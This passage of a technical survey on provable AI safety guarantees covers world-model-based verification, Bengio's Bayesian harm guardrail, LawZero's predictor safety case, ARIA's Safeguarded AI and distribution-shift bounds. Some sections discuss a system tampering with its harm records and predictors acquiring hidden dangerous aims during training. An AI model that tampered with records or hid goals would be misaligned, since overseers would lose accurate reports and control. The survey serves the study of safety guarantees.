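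Dalrymple and colleagues also list ways to make test results stronger. Testers can search for the worst inputs instead of drawing typical ones, or randomly vary the conditions of a simulation. They can also reason about components. If two redundant obstacle detectors each fail once in a thousand cases, and their failures are independent, both fail together once in a million. The failures do need to be independent, because two detectors that both fail in fog are little better than one. The list also includes a use for learning theory, since a rigorous theory of how deep networks generalise might let testers extrapolate from a limited set of conditions to a broader one.

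But they argue that any empirical evaluation still needs a strong assumption, such as that the test inputs sufficiently resemble deployment inputs. That assumption is hard to defend for a model that can recognise a test, or for a guarantee that should last for years while the inputs drift. They conclude that the most capable systems will need a model-based approach.

That conclusion needs a further assumption, because a world model is also built from past observations. The hope is that the laws people infer from those observations will still hold when the observed frequencies change. An engineer can use such laws to calculate how a bridge will behave under a load that no bridge has yet carried, which she could not do from a record of past bridges and their loads alone.

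### Outputs and outcomes

Suppose a system f receives an input x and produces an output f(x). A rule about outputs, such as "never steer by more than 30 degrees" or "never print a customer's card number", defines which pairs of input and output are acceptable. A verifier needs only the system and the rule to check whether the system complies.

A rule about outcomes, such as "never cause an injury", concerns what happens afterwards, and nothing in f determines that. Someone has to supply W(o | x, y), the probability of each outcome o after the system answers input x with output y. The requirement then becomes

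Σ W(o | x, f(x)) ≤ ε for every permitted input x

where the sum runs over all the harmful outcomes and ε is the highest acceptable probability of harm. W is the world model, and without it a verifier has nothing to put on the left-hand side. This is why Dalrymple and colleagues hold that only input-output properties can be verified without one.

Counting injuries after deployment doesn't require a world model, but the counts support claims only about the average over cases like those that occurred. A world model is needed to judge a particular action before anyone takes it.

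Some specifications also contain terms that nobody could evaluate from any record of outcomes. Dalrymple and colleagues mention, for example, how a group of wise people would hypothetically judge an outcome. Ammann wants to be able to limit the probability of harm relative to doing nothing, but nobody can observe both what the system did and what would have happened if it had done nothing.

Writing the specification is also difficult. Engineers routinely write specifications for narrow properties, such as keeping a robot from colliding with things, but "harm" has disputed borderline cases even when everyone agrees on the facts. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore allow several specifications at once, or a probability distribution over them. They exclude open-ended scores of how good the world is, because they require specifications that a system can satisfy completely, leaving no score to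 keep increasing.

### Six levels of world model

Dalrymple and colleagues rank approaches to the world model by how much safety each would give if somebody implemented it successfully.

| Level | What describes the world | How people can check it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing explicit; the assumptions are implicit in the training data and the way the system is built | There is no separate model to check |
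| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | By comparing its predictions with observations |
| 2 | A machine-learned generator of causal models with probabilities | By testing whether it gives enough credence to models that scientists have proposed |
| 3 | One or more causal models, possibly written with the help of machine learning | Human experts audit them fully |
| 4 | Models of real phenomena | By formal proof that they are sound abstractions of the laws of physics |
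| 5 | Nothing; the specification has to hold in every possible world | There is no model to check |

Level 5 gives the most safety, but few requirements can hold in every possible world. A limit on steering angles can, because it concerns only the output, but a requirement that nobody gets hurt can't be guaranteed this way, since almost any action would hurt someone in some conceivable world.

The i.i.d. assumption, which Skalse was willing to call a very simple world model, fits awkwardly on this scale. It belongs near Level 0 because it does not describe what the system's outputs do. Unlike the other assumptions at that level, it is explicit, so people can argue about it. It also has something in common with Level 5, because a generalisation bound holds for any distribution, as long as it stays the same.

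Engineers already write world models by hand for aircraft controllers and self-driving cars. For more complicated surroundings, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest learning the world model from data or having language models write it as a probabilistic program that people can read. Physics alone would not be enough, even with unlimited computing power. For example, whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that must be observed because nobody can deduce them from physical laws.

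People are the hardest part to model. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behaviour could be both interpretable and highly accurate, so they propose listing the things a person might do without giving them probabilities. The verifier then checks the specification against every item on the list. This would help with drivers who become more aggressive around autonomous cars. If the list already includes cutting in sharply, the guarantee still holds when drivers start doing it ten times as often, whereas a bound on the average failure rate would not. But the car would have to be more cautious and would often have to wait, because it must be safe against everything any driver might do.

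### Adding up the risk of ten actions

Suppose a warehouse robot takes one action at a time, and its verifier permits an action only if the world model puts the chance of an injury at no more than 1 per cent. The model gives a range, from 0 to 1 per cent, because it puts no probability on what nearby workers will do. Uncertainty of this kind, where nobody can justify a single probability, is called Knightian, after the economist Frank Knight. Let h₁ be the chance of harm at the first step, h₂ the chance at the second step if the first went well, and so on. Then

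P(no harm in ten steps) = (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂) … (1 − h₁₀) ≥ 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.904

so the chance of at least one injury lies somewhere between 0 and 9.6 per cent.

Each factor in the calculation already takes the earlier steps into account, so the steps don't have to be independent. The bound also holds however often the robot chooses each action. Somebody who tricks the robot into always taking its riskiest permitted action can raise the chance of an injury to at most 9.6 per cent. A bound on the average risk per action doesn't protect against this, because the riskiest action might be far worse than the average.

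The limit on risk per action has to be strict if the robot is to work for long. If each action carries a risk of up to 1 per cent, the total risk over 100 actions can reach 63 per cent. To keep that total below 1 per cent, the verifier must limit the risk of each action to about 0.01 per cent. These figures hold only within the model, and any chance that the model is wrong also accumulates over the steps.

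### A bound on harm from competing theories

In the warehouse example, somebody had to provide the right model. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, asked whether a system could limit the probability of harm when the right model is unknown. They wanted a guardrail that checks each action before it is taken and blocks it if the risk is too high.

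They illustrate the idea with a committee of wise people, one of whom has the correct theory of the world, but nobody knows which. If the committee averages its members' estimates of harm, the result may be lower than the correct member's estimate. If it adopts the most pessimistic estimate, the true risk cannot be higher. But real theories are not equally plausible, and a committee that acted on every far-fetched fear would never do anything, so the guardrail has to weigh each theory by the evidence.

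It does so with Bayes' rule. Each theory τ starts with a prior weight P(τ). After observing data D, the guardrail gives it a posterior weight proportional to P(τ) · P(D | τ), where P(D | τ) is the probability that the theory assigned to those data. Suppose three theories remain, with different estimates of the chance that some action causes harm:

| Theory | Posterior weight | Chance of harm | Weight × harm |
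|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 0.1% | 0.0007 |
| B | 20% | 2% | 0.004 |
| C | 10% | 30% | 0.03 |

The weighted average of the three estimates is about 3.5 per cent. The cautious choice is C, the theory with the largest product in the last column, so the guardrail uses C's risk estimate of 30 per cent.

For i.i.d. data, Bengio and colleagues proved that this choice eventually becomes safe. They assume that the theories are countable (they can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on), that the true theory is among them with a prior weight above zero, and that no two theories predict the same distribution of observations. As data accumulate, the true theory's posterior weight approaches 1, so from some point on it has the largest weight. If another theory then has a higher product of weight and harm, its estimate of harm must be higher, because its weight is no larger. The cautious estimate is therefore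 at least as high as the true risk.

This holds for every context at once, including contexts absent from the data, which no generalisation bound can offer. It is possible partly because the proposition requires that no two theories predict the same observations. That requirement excludes theories that agree on everything anyone observes but disagree about a disaster that has not happened yet, which are exactly the theories a safety engineer would worry about. The proposition also does not specify how much data is enough, so a developer cannot tell whether the safe period has begun. Hoeffding's bound, by contrast, is valid for any sample size.

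### Dropping the i.i.d. assumption

Bengio and colleagues regard the i.i.d. assumption as unrealistic, so they proved a second result without it. In this result, each theory is a probability distribution over whole sequences of observations, so it can include trends, seasons and how people react to the system. Two theories may also predict the same observations.

The guardrail ranks the theories by posterior weight and shortlists each one whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and all the theories ranked above it. It then uses the highest estimate of harm from the shortlisted theories. In the example, setting α to 0.15 keeps A and B but drops C, so the estimated risk is 2 per cent. Setting α to 0.05 keeps C as well, which raises the estimate to 30 per cent.

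If α is smaller than δ · P(τ\*), where τ\* is the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the guardrail's estimate is never below the true risk in any context. The proof relies on the fact that the reciprocal of the true theory's posterior weight never rises on average. Bengio and colleagues compare this reciprocal to the price of a share that nobody can expect to profit from by holding. If such a share could grow twentyfold with a probability above 1 in 20, buyers could expect a profit, so the probability must be 1 in 20 or less. In the same way, the chance that the true theory's weight ever falls below a twentieth of its prior weight is at most 5 per cent. As long as its weight stays above that level, the true theory remains on the shortlist.

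The distribution can therefore shift without breaking the guarantee, provided that the true theory describes how it shifts. Like a PAC-Bayes bound, this guarantee depends on the prior. A PAC-Bayes bound is looser when the prior gives little weight to the model that training produces, and the developer can calculate how much looser because she has that model. This guarantee depends on the prior weight of the true theory. Nobody knows which theory that is, so nobody can confirm that α is small enough.

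α may have to be extremely small. With 1,024 equally weighted theories and δ = 0.05, it must be below about 0.00005. If the true theory takes 1,000 bits to write down and the prior halves with each bit, α must be below about 5 × 10⁻³⁰³. Almost any theory that the data have not overwhelmingly refuted could then stay on the shortlist and block an action.

This provides some protection against dangers that nobody has sampled, because a theory in which a particular phrasing leads to catastrophe stays under consideration until evidence counts against it. But theories that wrongly treat harmless phrasings as catastrophic also stay under consideration, which can make the system too cautious. Bengio and colleagues list excessive caution first among their open problems.

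They also consider theories that differ only about what the records mean. In one theory the records mean that harm has occurred, and in the other they mean that the system has *recorded* harm. No data can distinguish the two while the recording works, and both are likely to stay on the shortlist if α is small enough. A system that counts tampering with the records as harm could then avoid the first instance of tampering. But if tampering does happen, the data start to favour the theory about recorded harm.

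### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested their guardrails on a simulated slot machine with ten arms. Each arm has ten features that are either on or off, and its average reward is the number of its active features that appear on a hidden list. Random noise is added to each reward. The agent can see the features but has to work out the list from its rewards, starting with equal weight on all 1,024 possible lists. It favours arms that it expects to give high rewards. But if a reward exceeds a threshold, the machine explodes and the episode ends, so the arms with the highest average rewards are also the most dangerous. The data are not i.i.d., because the agent changes its choices as it learns.

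They ran 10,000 episodes of up to 25 steps and compared four guardrails, each of which blocks any arm whose estimated chance of an explosion exceeds a limit. The first estimates that chance using the cautious choice from the i.i.d. result, although that result's conditions do not hold here. The second uses the shortlist, the third uses the plain average over theories, and the fourth uses the true risk, which would be unavailable in practice.

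When the limit was low enough, the cheating guardrail allowed almost no explosions and the averaging one allowed none. With a limit of 10 per cent per step, even the cheating guardrail allowed many, because the risk accumulates over steps, as in the warehouse example. An agent that took a 10 per cent risk at each of 25 steps would have a 93 per cent chance of an explosion.

The shortlist guardrail's performance depended strongly on α. With α near 0, the guardrail blocked almost every arm, so the agent rarely exploded but got little reward. With α near 1, it blocked few arms, and explosions were frequent. At values in between, it did about as well as the plain average, sometimes with less reward and more explosions, and sometimes the reverse. The cautious choice from the i.i.d. result was about as conservative as the shortlist with a low α.

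The theorem covers only the conservative end of this range. In this experiment, it guarantees that the estimate is high enough with probability at least 1 − 1,024α, which is informative only if α is below about 0.001. At larger values, the estimates were still high enough far more often than the theorem guarantees, but mostly for the safer arms. For arms with a true risk of 50 per cent, a large α usually gave an estimate that was too low. The experiment was also an easy case, because the list was certain to include the true theory and, with 1,024 theories, was short enough for a computer to check in full.

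### Whether anyone can establish the conditions

The online note *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* accepts both theorems but objects to the condition about the true theory, which it calls "co-circular" with the guarantee. It argues that to know the guarantee applies, a developer would have to verify that her list contains a theory that correctly describes the world in every detail relevant to harm. For a system that works in open-ended surroundings, this amounts to verifying that its world model is adequate, which is the safety problem the bound was supposed to solve.

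The note also claims that the bound has no approximate version to fall back on if the true theory is missing. For harm, this is right. Bengio and colleagues describe an approximate version for i.i.d. data, in which the posterior settles on the theories closest to the truth. But they measure closeness by relative entropy, an average over everything observed, and a rare event contributes very little to it. Putting a one-in-a-million disaster at one in a billion adds almost nothing to a theory's distance from the truth, so the closest theory available may be badly wrong about the risk that matters most.

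The charge of circularity is less convincing, because a list can contain the true theory without anybody knowing which one it is. If the world is computable, for instance, the countable list of all computer programs contains a correct description of it. The developer then doesn't have to check that the list is adequate, but the right program would have a minute prior weight. α would have to be smaller still, and the guardrail would have to guard against the harms predicted by an immense number of alternatives, which no computer could evaluate in full. So she can make the condition easier to believe, but only with a guardrail that permits less and is harder to compute.

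Dalrymple and colleagues had already argued, in a more general defence, that every safety strategy relies on beliefs about the world that could be false, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a fair reply to anyone who prefers tests, though stating beliefs explicitly does not make them true. The note describes its criticism as a statement of what the research still needs, not as a refutation.

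### LawZero's safety case

Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, in June 2025 to build what he calls Scientist AI, a system that predicts what will happen, has no goals of its own, and can serve as a guardrail for other AI systems. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out the safety case. The predictor learns to approximate the Bayesian posterior over statements in ordinary language. Its training data distinguish "somebody claimed X" from "X is true", so that it explains what people write instead of imitating them. Training never rewards it for the consequences of its answers. Before the system releases an answer, a guardrail uses the predictor to estimate how much harm the release might do, and withholds the answer if the risk is too high.

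The main theorem concerns predictors that develop hidden aims during training:

P(training yields a dangerous predictor) ≤ C · R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among randomly initialised ones with similar scores on the training objective, and C is the factor by which training can raise that share. To use invented numbers, if one in a billion were dangerous and training multiplied this by a thousand, the probability of ending up with a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. Bengio and his co-authors have not measured R and C, but they argue that both are small because serious harm would take many coordinated errors and nothing in training rewards such coordination.

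The paper's treatment of generalisation is also unusual, because the guarantee is relative to the posterior, which is also the training target. Given the prior and the data, every question has a definite correct answer, even one about conditions that have never occurred. The usual question of whether performance carries over from training to deployment becomes whether training has brought the predictor close enough to the posterior, which depends on computing power. But the posterior can be wrong. If the data predate the aggressive drivers, a predictor might match the posterior and give a low risk of collision, and the guarantee would still hold. Bengio and his co-authors acknowledge that their theorems do not settle whether the posterior accounts for the relevant hazards.

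The paper still requires every future event to share a causal mechanism with some past event, on the grounds that causal laws do not change. This is a weaker assumption than a fixed distribution. Snow can become more common, or questions about drug doses can rise from 1 to 20 per cent of a chatbot's traffic, as long as the same laws connect causes to effects.

The argument that the predictor is accurate again relies on averages. It assumes that, with enough training, the predictor comes close to the posterior on all but a vanishing share of the queries it meets in deployment. The paper concedes that the predictor may remain overconfident on improbable queries, and its scope excludes adversarial queries, deliberate misuse, and honest mistakes caused by too little data. The argument therefore does not cover an attacker who uses one rare, dangerous phrasing.

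So far LawZero has published a design and an argument for it. The paper lists requirements for the step that labels the training data but gives no finished algorithm for it. LawZero's announcement, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), describes the result as "not an absolute guarantee" and proposes experiments to test its assumptions. LawZero now has much more money for these experiments. In September 2026, the Canadian and German governments committed C$300 million, which will help pay for more researchers, an office in Berlin and dedicated computing infrastructure in Canada, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*.

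### From gatekeepers to verified software

The Singapore Consensus, a 2025 statement of research priorities by an international group of AI researchers, judged that methods of this kind cannot yet give strong assurance about frontier systems, the most capable AI models. The largest public attempt to change this, Safeguarded AI, has since altered its plans. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funded the programme with £59 million, and Dalrymple designed it and at first directed it. Its original thesis, from early 2024, was that frontier AI could do useful work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees, and that success would help build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind a "gatekeeper" that verifies what it does.

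In November 2025, the agency announced that it had dropped a planned £18 million project to develop machine learning for the gatekeeper. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that frontier models had improved faster than he expected, and that many of the capabilities the project was meant to develop would probably arrive without it. He also thought it more likely than not that none of the applicants would have been chosen. The agency moved the money to tools that help AI agents write mathematical models and proofs. Ammann, who now directs the programme, says the change was also made because timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

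The programme runs until the end of 2027 and is starting with cybersecurity. Ammann points to an earlier American programme in which formally verified components, including seL4 (the core of an operating system), withstood sustained attacks on real machines, one of them a manned helicopter. Formal verification has taken too much labour to use on large systems, and she expects AI to reduce that labour. Good world models are also easier to write for cybersecurity, because much of a program's environment is a computer that engineers designed and documented. Work on systems that involve physical processes or people, such as power grids and clinical trials, is planned for later.

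A proof about a firewall holds whether or not anyone trusts the AI that wrote the firewall. It doesn't cover that AI's other actions, so the programme's first guarantees will be much narrower than those the gatekeeper would have given. The current call for proposals on ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page asks teams to build security software with machine-checked proofs, under explicit assumptions about what an attacker can do. The teams will work in eight-week cycles, and a separate team will attack each verified system to look for weaknesses the proofs did not cover.

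## Bounds that add a term for the difference between training and deployment

A developer who has no world model can still start from a generalisation bound, which limits the risk under test conditions, and add a term for how much deployment differs from those conditions. Learning theorists have studied such terms for about twenty years under the name of domain adaptation, which means learning from one distribution in order to perform well on another. The proofs are short, but it is hard to find out how large the term has to be.

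Suppose a car's camera system has to report whether a pedestrian is in its path, and the developer checks one picture from each test drive. The system errs on 0.1 per cent of pictures from dry roads and 20 per cent of pictures taken in snow. It snowed on 1 per cent of the test drives, so the test risk is 0.99 × 0.1 + 0.01 × 20, or about 0.3 per cent. The cars are then sold in a region where it snows on 30 per cent of drives, and the risk rises to 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 20, or about 6.1 per cent. This is an example of covariate shift, because snowy pictures have become more common while the system and the difficulty of each picture have stayed the same. Before selling the first car, the developer would want a bound on the risk that is above 6.1 per cent but still low enough to be useful.

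### The total variation inequality

The crudest allowance is the total variation distance, which is the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Here that event is snow, and the gap is 30 − 1 = 29 percentage points. For any loss between 0 and 1,

R_dep(h) ≤ R_test(h) + TV(P_test, P_dep)

where "test" and "dep" stand for the test and deployment distributions. The move to the snowy region takes 29 per cent of the probability away from dry roads and gives it to snow. This really adds 0.29 × (20 − 0.1), or about 5.8 points, to the risk. But the inequality has to hold for every system, including one that never errs on the drives that disappeared and always errs on the ones that replaced them, so it adds the full 29 points. The resulting limit of 29.3 per cent is true and nearly useless.

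*Lecture 2* (Tian, 2024) adds a further term to the bound for the share of inputs whose correct answer changes. The first theorem in *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010) uses a distance twice as large, which would raise the limit to 58.3 per cent. Ben-David and colleagues object to such bounds because the distance counts every difference between the distributions, including those that don't affect the model's errors, and because nobody can estimate it accurately from samples of arbitrary distributions. The developer knows that the distance is 0.29 only because she has weather records and believes that nothing else has changed. She could not work it out from the pictures alone, because no two are identical, even from the same road on the same afternoon.

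For language models, the distance is usually too large for the bound to be useful. If something new replaced a tenth of the traffic, the inequality would raise Lamb and colleagues' best BeaverTails certificate from 16.9 to 26.9 per cent. But a new version of the chatbot words nearly every answer differently, which pushes the distance close to 1 and the certificate to 100 per cent, even if the new answers are no harder to judge.

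### Reweighting the test results

A developer who knows which conditions will become more common, and by how much, can do far better by counting her test results again. She gives each test picture x the weight

w(x) = P_dep(x) / P_test(x)

which is 0.30/0.01 = 30 for snow and 0.70/0.99 ≈ 0.71 for dry roads. Multiplying P_test(x) by this weight gives P_dep(x), so the weighted average loss over test conditions equals the deployment risk. In the example it is 0.01 × 30 × 20 + 0.99 × 0.71 × 0.1, which is the correct 6.1 per cent. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety*, a survey of how the two fields overlap, give this formula as an unbiased estimate of deployment risk.

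Unbiased estimates can still be noisy. Suppose the developer has 10,000 test pictures, of which 100 show snow, and the system errs on 20 of those and on 10 of the others. Each error in snow adds 0.3 percentage points to her estimate, so a few more or fewer errors by chance change it noticeably. The variance is about 32 times what it would be for 10,000 pictures from deployment, so her estimate is only about as precise as one from 320 deployment pictures. This makes sense because 320 deployment pictures would include about 96 of snow, close to the 100 she has. Hoeffding's bound is affected even more because the weighted loss now ranges from 0 to 30. The margin for 10,000 examples grows from 1.2 percentage points to 37, and she would need 900 times as many pictures to bring it back down.

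If she is sure that only the amount of snow changes, she can avoid most of this by bounding the error rate separately for each kind of weather. Exact binomial limits, with the permitted 5 per cent chance of failure split between the two, put the error rate at no more than 29.2 per cent in snow and 0.19 per cent on dry roads. With snow on 30 per cent of drives, the overall limit is 8.9 per cent, which is a useful certificate.

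She may instead know only that no condition will become more than 30 times as common as in her tests. The deployment risk is then at most 30 times the test risk, or 9 per cent, and about 12 per cent once she allows for having estimated the test risk from 10,000 pictures. Simchowitz, Ajay and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Learning under Heterogeneous Distribution Shift*, call this the standard bound and think it is often too pessimistic. They ask, for example, whether new loads or new terrain are the greater concern for a four-legged robot that carries loads. They proved that when a predictor adds a contribution from a simple feature to one from a complex feature, a shift in the simple feature does less damage than the standard bound suggests, because training learns the simple part more accurately. Their experiments with image recognition and imitation learning showed the same tendency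 in deep networks. This could help a developer decide which shifts to test for, but the theorem covers only predictors with this additive form, and she would have to assume that hers has it.

Reweighting fails when the tests contain no snow. The weight for snow is then 0.30/0, and a developer who applies the formula to the pictures she has gets an estimated error rate of 0.07 per cent, because the missing pictures contribute nothing. Reweighting works little better when snow is very rare in testing. If it falls on one test drive in 10,000, each snowy picture has a weight of 3,000. A sample of 10,000 pictures has a 37 per cent chance of containing no snowy ones. If it contains exactly one, the estimate is about 0.07 per cent if the system got that picture right and about 30 per cent if it got it wrong.

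The weights are also hard to find when nobody can sort the inputs into a few known conditions. Liu and colleagues describe methods that get weights in other ways, such as Just Train Twice, which first trains a simple model and then gives extra weight to the examples it got wrong. This may well produce a more robust model, but an average with those weights doesn't estimate the risk in deployment, so it can't support a certificate.

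### The domain adaptation bound

Ben-David, Blitzer and their co-authors wanted an allowance that a developer could estimate from unlabelled pictures, which are much cheaper than labelled ones. For a class H of models that each give a yes-or-no answer, they proved that every model h in the class satisfies

R_dep(h) ≤ R_test(h) + ½ d(P_test, P_dep) + λ

The term ½ d is the largest difference, over all pairs of models in H, between how often the two models disagree on test pictures and how often they disagree on deployment pictures. The last term, λ, is the lowest value of R_test + R_dep that any model in H achieves, so it is small only if some model in H does well on both test and deployment pictures.

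The proof compares h with that best single model, h\*. In deployment, h's error rate is at most h\*'s error rate plus the rate at which the two models disagree. That disagreement rate is at most ½ d higher than in testing, where it is at most the sum of their error rates. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

The advantage of d over total variation is that it excludes differences that no model in H can react to. To estimate it, the developer trains a classifier to tell test pictures from deployment pictures. She doesn't need to know which pictures contain pedestrians. If the two sets are indistinguishable, the classifier's error rates on them add up to 1, and if they are easy to separate, the sum is near 0. One minus this sum is her estimate of ½ d. In the snow example, the best classifier guesses "deployment" whenever it detects snow. It is wrong about 1 per cent of the test pictures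 and 70 per cent of the deployment pictures, so the estimate is 1 − 0.71 = 0.29. The allowance is again 29 points, before λ is added. Any class of models that can recognise snow will give this result, and a class that can't would be a poor choice for the camera system.

The estimate is a lower limit on d, but the theorem requires an upper limit. The estimate can be too low because the trained classifier may not be the best one in its class, and because the bound concerns pairs of models, which can produce larger gaps than single models. Ben-David and colleagues acknowledge that computing an upper limit is intractable even for linear classifiers.

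They tested the theory on Amazon reviews, using models trained on one kind of product to tell positive reviews from negative ones for another. The estimated distance was a good guide to how much accuracy a model lost when it moved from, for example, books to clothing. They did not offer the bound itself as a usable number, and it would have been too large to be useful because the theorem adds a term for the error in estimating the distance from a sample. For their linear models with 1,600 word features and 5,000 unlabelled reviews of each kind of product, that term is about 9.7, although an error rate cannot exceed 1. Reducing it to 0.1 would take nearly 100 million reviews of each kind.

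Collecting more unlabelled pictures does not help to estimate λ, because λ depends on the correct answers in deployment, which unlabelled pictures do not provide. For the reviews, Ben-David and colleagues assumed that λ was negligible because a word like "excellent" is praise whatever the product. They remark that anyone with enough labelled target data to estimate λ would have no need to adapt a model from elsewhere. A change in the correct answers can raise λ even when d is 0. After an election, for example, people may ask "Who is the prime minister?" exactly as often as before, but no single model can give both the old answer and the new one.

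Even the unlabelled pictures have to come from deployment, so the developer can compute this bound before launch only if she has run a representative pilot. If she can label pictures from the pilot, she should probably just test on those instead. In the setting of the review experiments, once there are about 3,130 labelled target examples, it is best, according to the theory, to train on them alone, however many source examples are available.

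Since d can be estimated and λ can't, engineers have tried to drive d towards 0 by training networks whose internal representations look the same in training and deployment. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) gives a small example in which a network's representations match perfectly but its target error is arbitrarily bad. A camera system could fail this way if it represented snowy roads with pedestrians like dry, empty roads, and snowy, empty roads like dry roads with pedestrians. The two sets of representations could be identical and its test error on dry roads tiny, yet it would be wrong about almost every snowy picture.

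### Two deployments that look the same

*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) proves that a cleverer use of the same data can't get rid of d or λ. The learner has labelled examples from the source and unlabelled examples from the target, and can assume covariate shift, meaning that the correct answer for any given input is the same in both places. One theorem shows that this assumption and a small d are not enough for successful learning, and the other shows that the assumption and a small λ are not enough either. In both cases there are distributions for which every learner, however large its samples, has at least a 50 per cent chance of an error of at least 50 per cent under some labelling of the target.

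The reasoning is easiest to follow when d is small. Suppose evenly spaced points on a line are numbered in order. The source consists of the odd points, all labelled 0, and the target consists of the even points. The models are thresholds, which predict one label to the left of some position and the other label to the right. Odd and even points alternate so finely that no pair of thresholds can distinguish the two distributions, so d is tiny.

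Suppose every even point has the label 0 in one world and the label 1 in another. The promise holds in both, because no point belongs to both source and target, so no point's label can change between them. The learner receives the same data in both worlds. Any answer its model gives for an even point is right in one world and wrong in the other, so the model's error rates in the two worlds add up to 1 and at least one of them is 50 per cent or more.

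The case of a small λ is similar. The target lies in a region where the source has very little probability, so a model can fit either labelling of that region with little added error on the source.

The theorems are about learning, but the argument also applies to certificates. A bound calculated from the same data would have to be valid in both worlds, so it could not be below 50 per cent.

Covariate shift seemed like a strong assumption in the snow example because "snow" was a single condition that the developer had tested 100 times. For raw pictures it restricts almost nothing, because it only concerns identical pictures, and no picture from deployment is identical to a test picture. Reweighting relied on the further assumption that snowy pictures in the new region are like snowy pictures in the tests, which is a claim about snow, pedestrians and cameras. The same paper describes two learning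 tasks that are hard to tell apart from the available data. Reweighting lowers the error from about 100 per cent to about 0 in one task, and raises it from about 0 to about 100 per cent in the other.

Ben-David and Urner, in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, later let the learner rely on much stronger assumptions, including that a small class contains a perfect model for the target. The number of examples the learner needs still grows without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. In some settings they found that most of these examples can be unlabelled, which makes the requirement easier to meet, although the total number is still large.

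### Replacing λ with a critic

Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, accept that no bound is possible without assumptions and look for an assumption that people might reasonably believe. They are dissatisfied with methods that predict a model's accuracy from unlabelled data. These methods do well on average but tend to overestimate accuracy, especially under large shifts.

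The method trains a second model, the critic, to agree with the system on test pictures and disagree with it on deployment pictures. The allowance added to the bound is the critic's disagreement rate in deployment minus its rate in testing. If the correct answers replaced the critic's, this difference would equal the rise in the system's error rate from testing to deployment. The bound therefore holds if that rise is no larger than the allowance. The critic is kept simple, as a linear classifier on features that a network has already learned, to stop it from disagreeing with the system on every deployment picture.

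Suppose the most hostile critic the developer can find reports a pedestrian in every snowy picture, while the system reports one in half of them. The two disagree on 15 per cent of deployment pictures and 0.5 per cent of test pictures, so the allowance is 14.5 points and the limit on deployment error is 14.8 per cent. If she has 10,000 pictures of each kind, she must add a sampling margin of 2.7 points. Before that margin, the limit is half the total variation limit, and it is valid because the error rises by only 5.8 points, less than the allowance.

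Rosenfeld and Garg found that their bound almost always held on a wide range of image benchmarks, and that it stayed informative even when accuracy fell by as much as 70 per cent. This is the most practical result of its kind so far. However, they acknowledge that, apart from sampling error, their assumption is equivalent to the bound itself, so a developer who can't check the bound can't check the assumption either. The benchmark results are evidence that the assumption usually holds for similar shifts.

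Later work found a problem with how the critic is trained. Disagreement is all or nothing, so gradient-based training can't optimise it directly, and programmers substitute a smooth function. Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates*, proved that optimising the existing substitutes, including Rosenfeld and Garg's, can fail to find the most hostile critic even with unlimited data. A weaker critic can make the reported limit on risk too low. If training produced one with a discrepancy of only 3 points, the developer would report a limit of about 3.3 per cent, before adding the sampling margin, when the true risk was 6.1 per cent. Marchant and colleagues designed a substitute without this flaw, and it found a more hostile critic in almost 80 per cent of the cases they tested. It was also much more robust when they chose the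 target data adversarially. But their proof also assumes unlimited data, so it doesn't guarantee that a particular training run has found the most hostile critic.

### Guarding against a set of distributions

If the developer has no deployment data, she can choose a set of distributions to cover and calculate the model's highest risk across them. Distributionally robust optimisation trains a model to minimise this worst-case risk. For a finished model, the worst-case risk can serve as a certificate, provided that the deployment distribution lies in the set. The calculations for the sets below use the camera system's true error rates and ignore sampling error.

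| Distributions in the set | Highest risk |
|---|---|
| Snow on up to 10% of drives | 2.1% |
| Snow on up to 30% of drives | 6.1% |
| Snow on up to 50% of drives | 10.1% |
| Every condition at most 30 times as common as in testing | 9.0% |
| Everything within a total variation distance of 0.29 | 29.3% |

The last two rows give the same limits as the earlier bounds, so those bounds correspond to particular choices of set. Liu and colleagues list several standard choices. One of them, conditional value at risk, averages the loss over the worst cases. Averaging over the worst thirtieth of cases gives the 9 per cent in the table.

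The mathematics does not determine how large the set should be. *A New Perspective On AI Safety Through Control Theory Methodologies* (Ullrich, Zimmer et al., 2025) describes the technique as protection against "predefined changes", so someone has to choose which changes to include. A developer who allows for snow on up to 10 per cent of drives can correctly calculate and advertise a risk of 2.1 per cent, but the guarantee does not apply if it snows on more drives than that. Because the developer has a motive to keep the set small, a regulator or an insurer would be better placed to choose its size. The set can also be too large, since a model trained for a region where it snows half the time may be worse on dry roads.

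For some physical changes, there are good grounds for choosing how large a change to assume. Weather services have records of past winters, and a regulator could insist on using the snowiest. Ullrich and colleagues mention signal noise, production tolerances and recalibration as sources of small deviations that engineers should expect, and manufacturers already set limits for many of these. There is no comparable record for predicting what people will ask a chatbot next year.

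Attackers are an even harder case, because an attacker who finds a rare phrasing that always produces a catastrophic output can send only that phrasing, making the risk on their prompts 100 per cent. A bound that covers a set of distributions including the attacker's must therefore allow for total failure.

### Language models that reason in steps

*Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (Liang, Yuan and Zhou, 2026) applies a bound with a term for distribution shift to language models that write out intermediate steps before they answer. The model it studies has learned individual steps but has never been trained on the whole task. For example, the model may have learned to translate English into French and French into German, and must now translate English into German.

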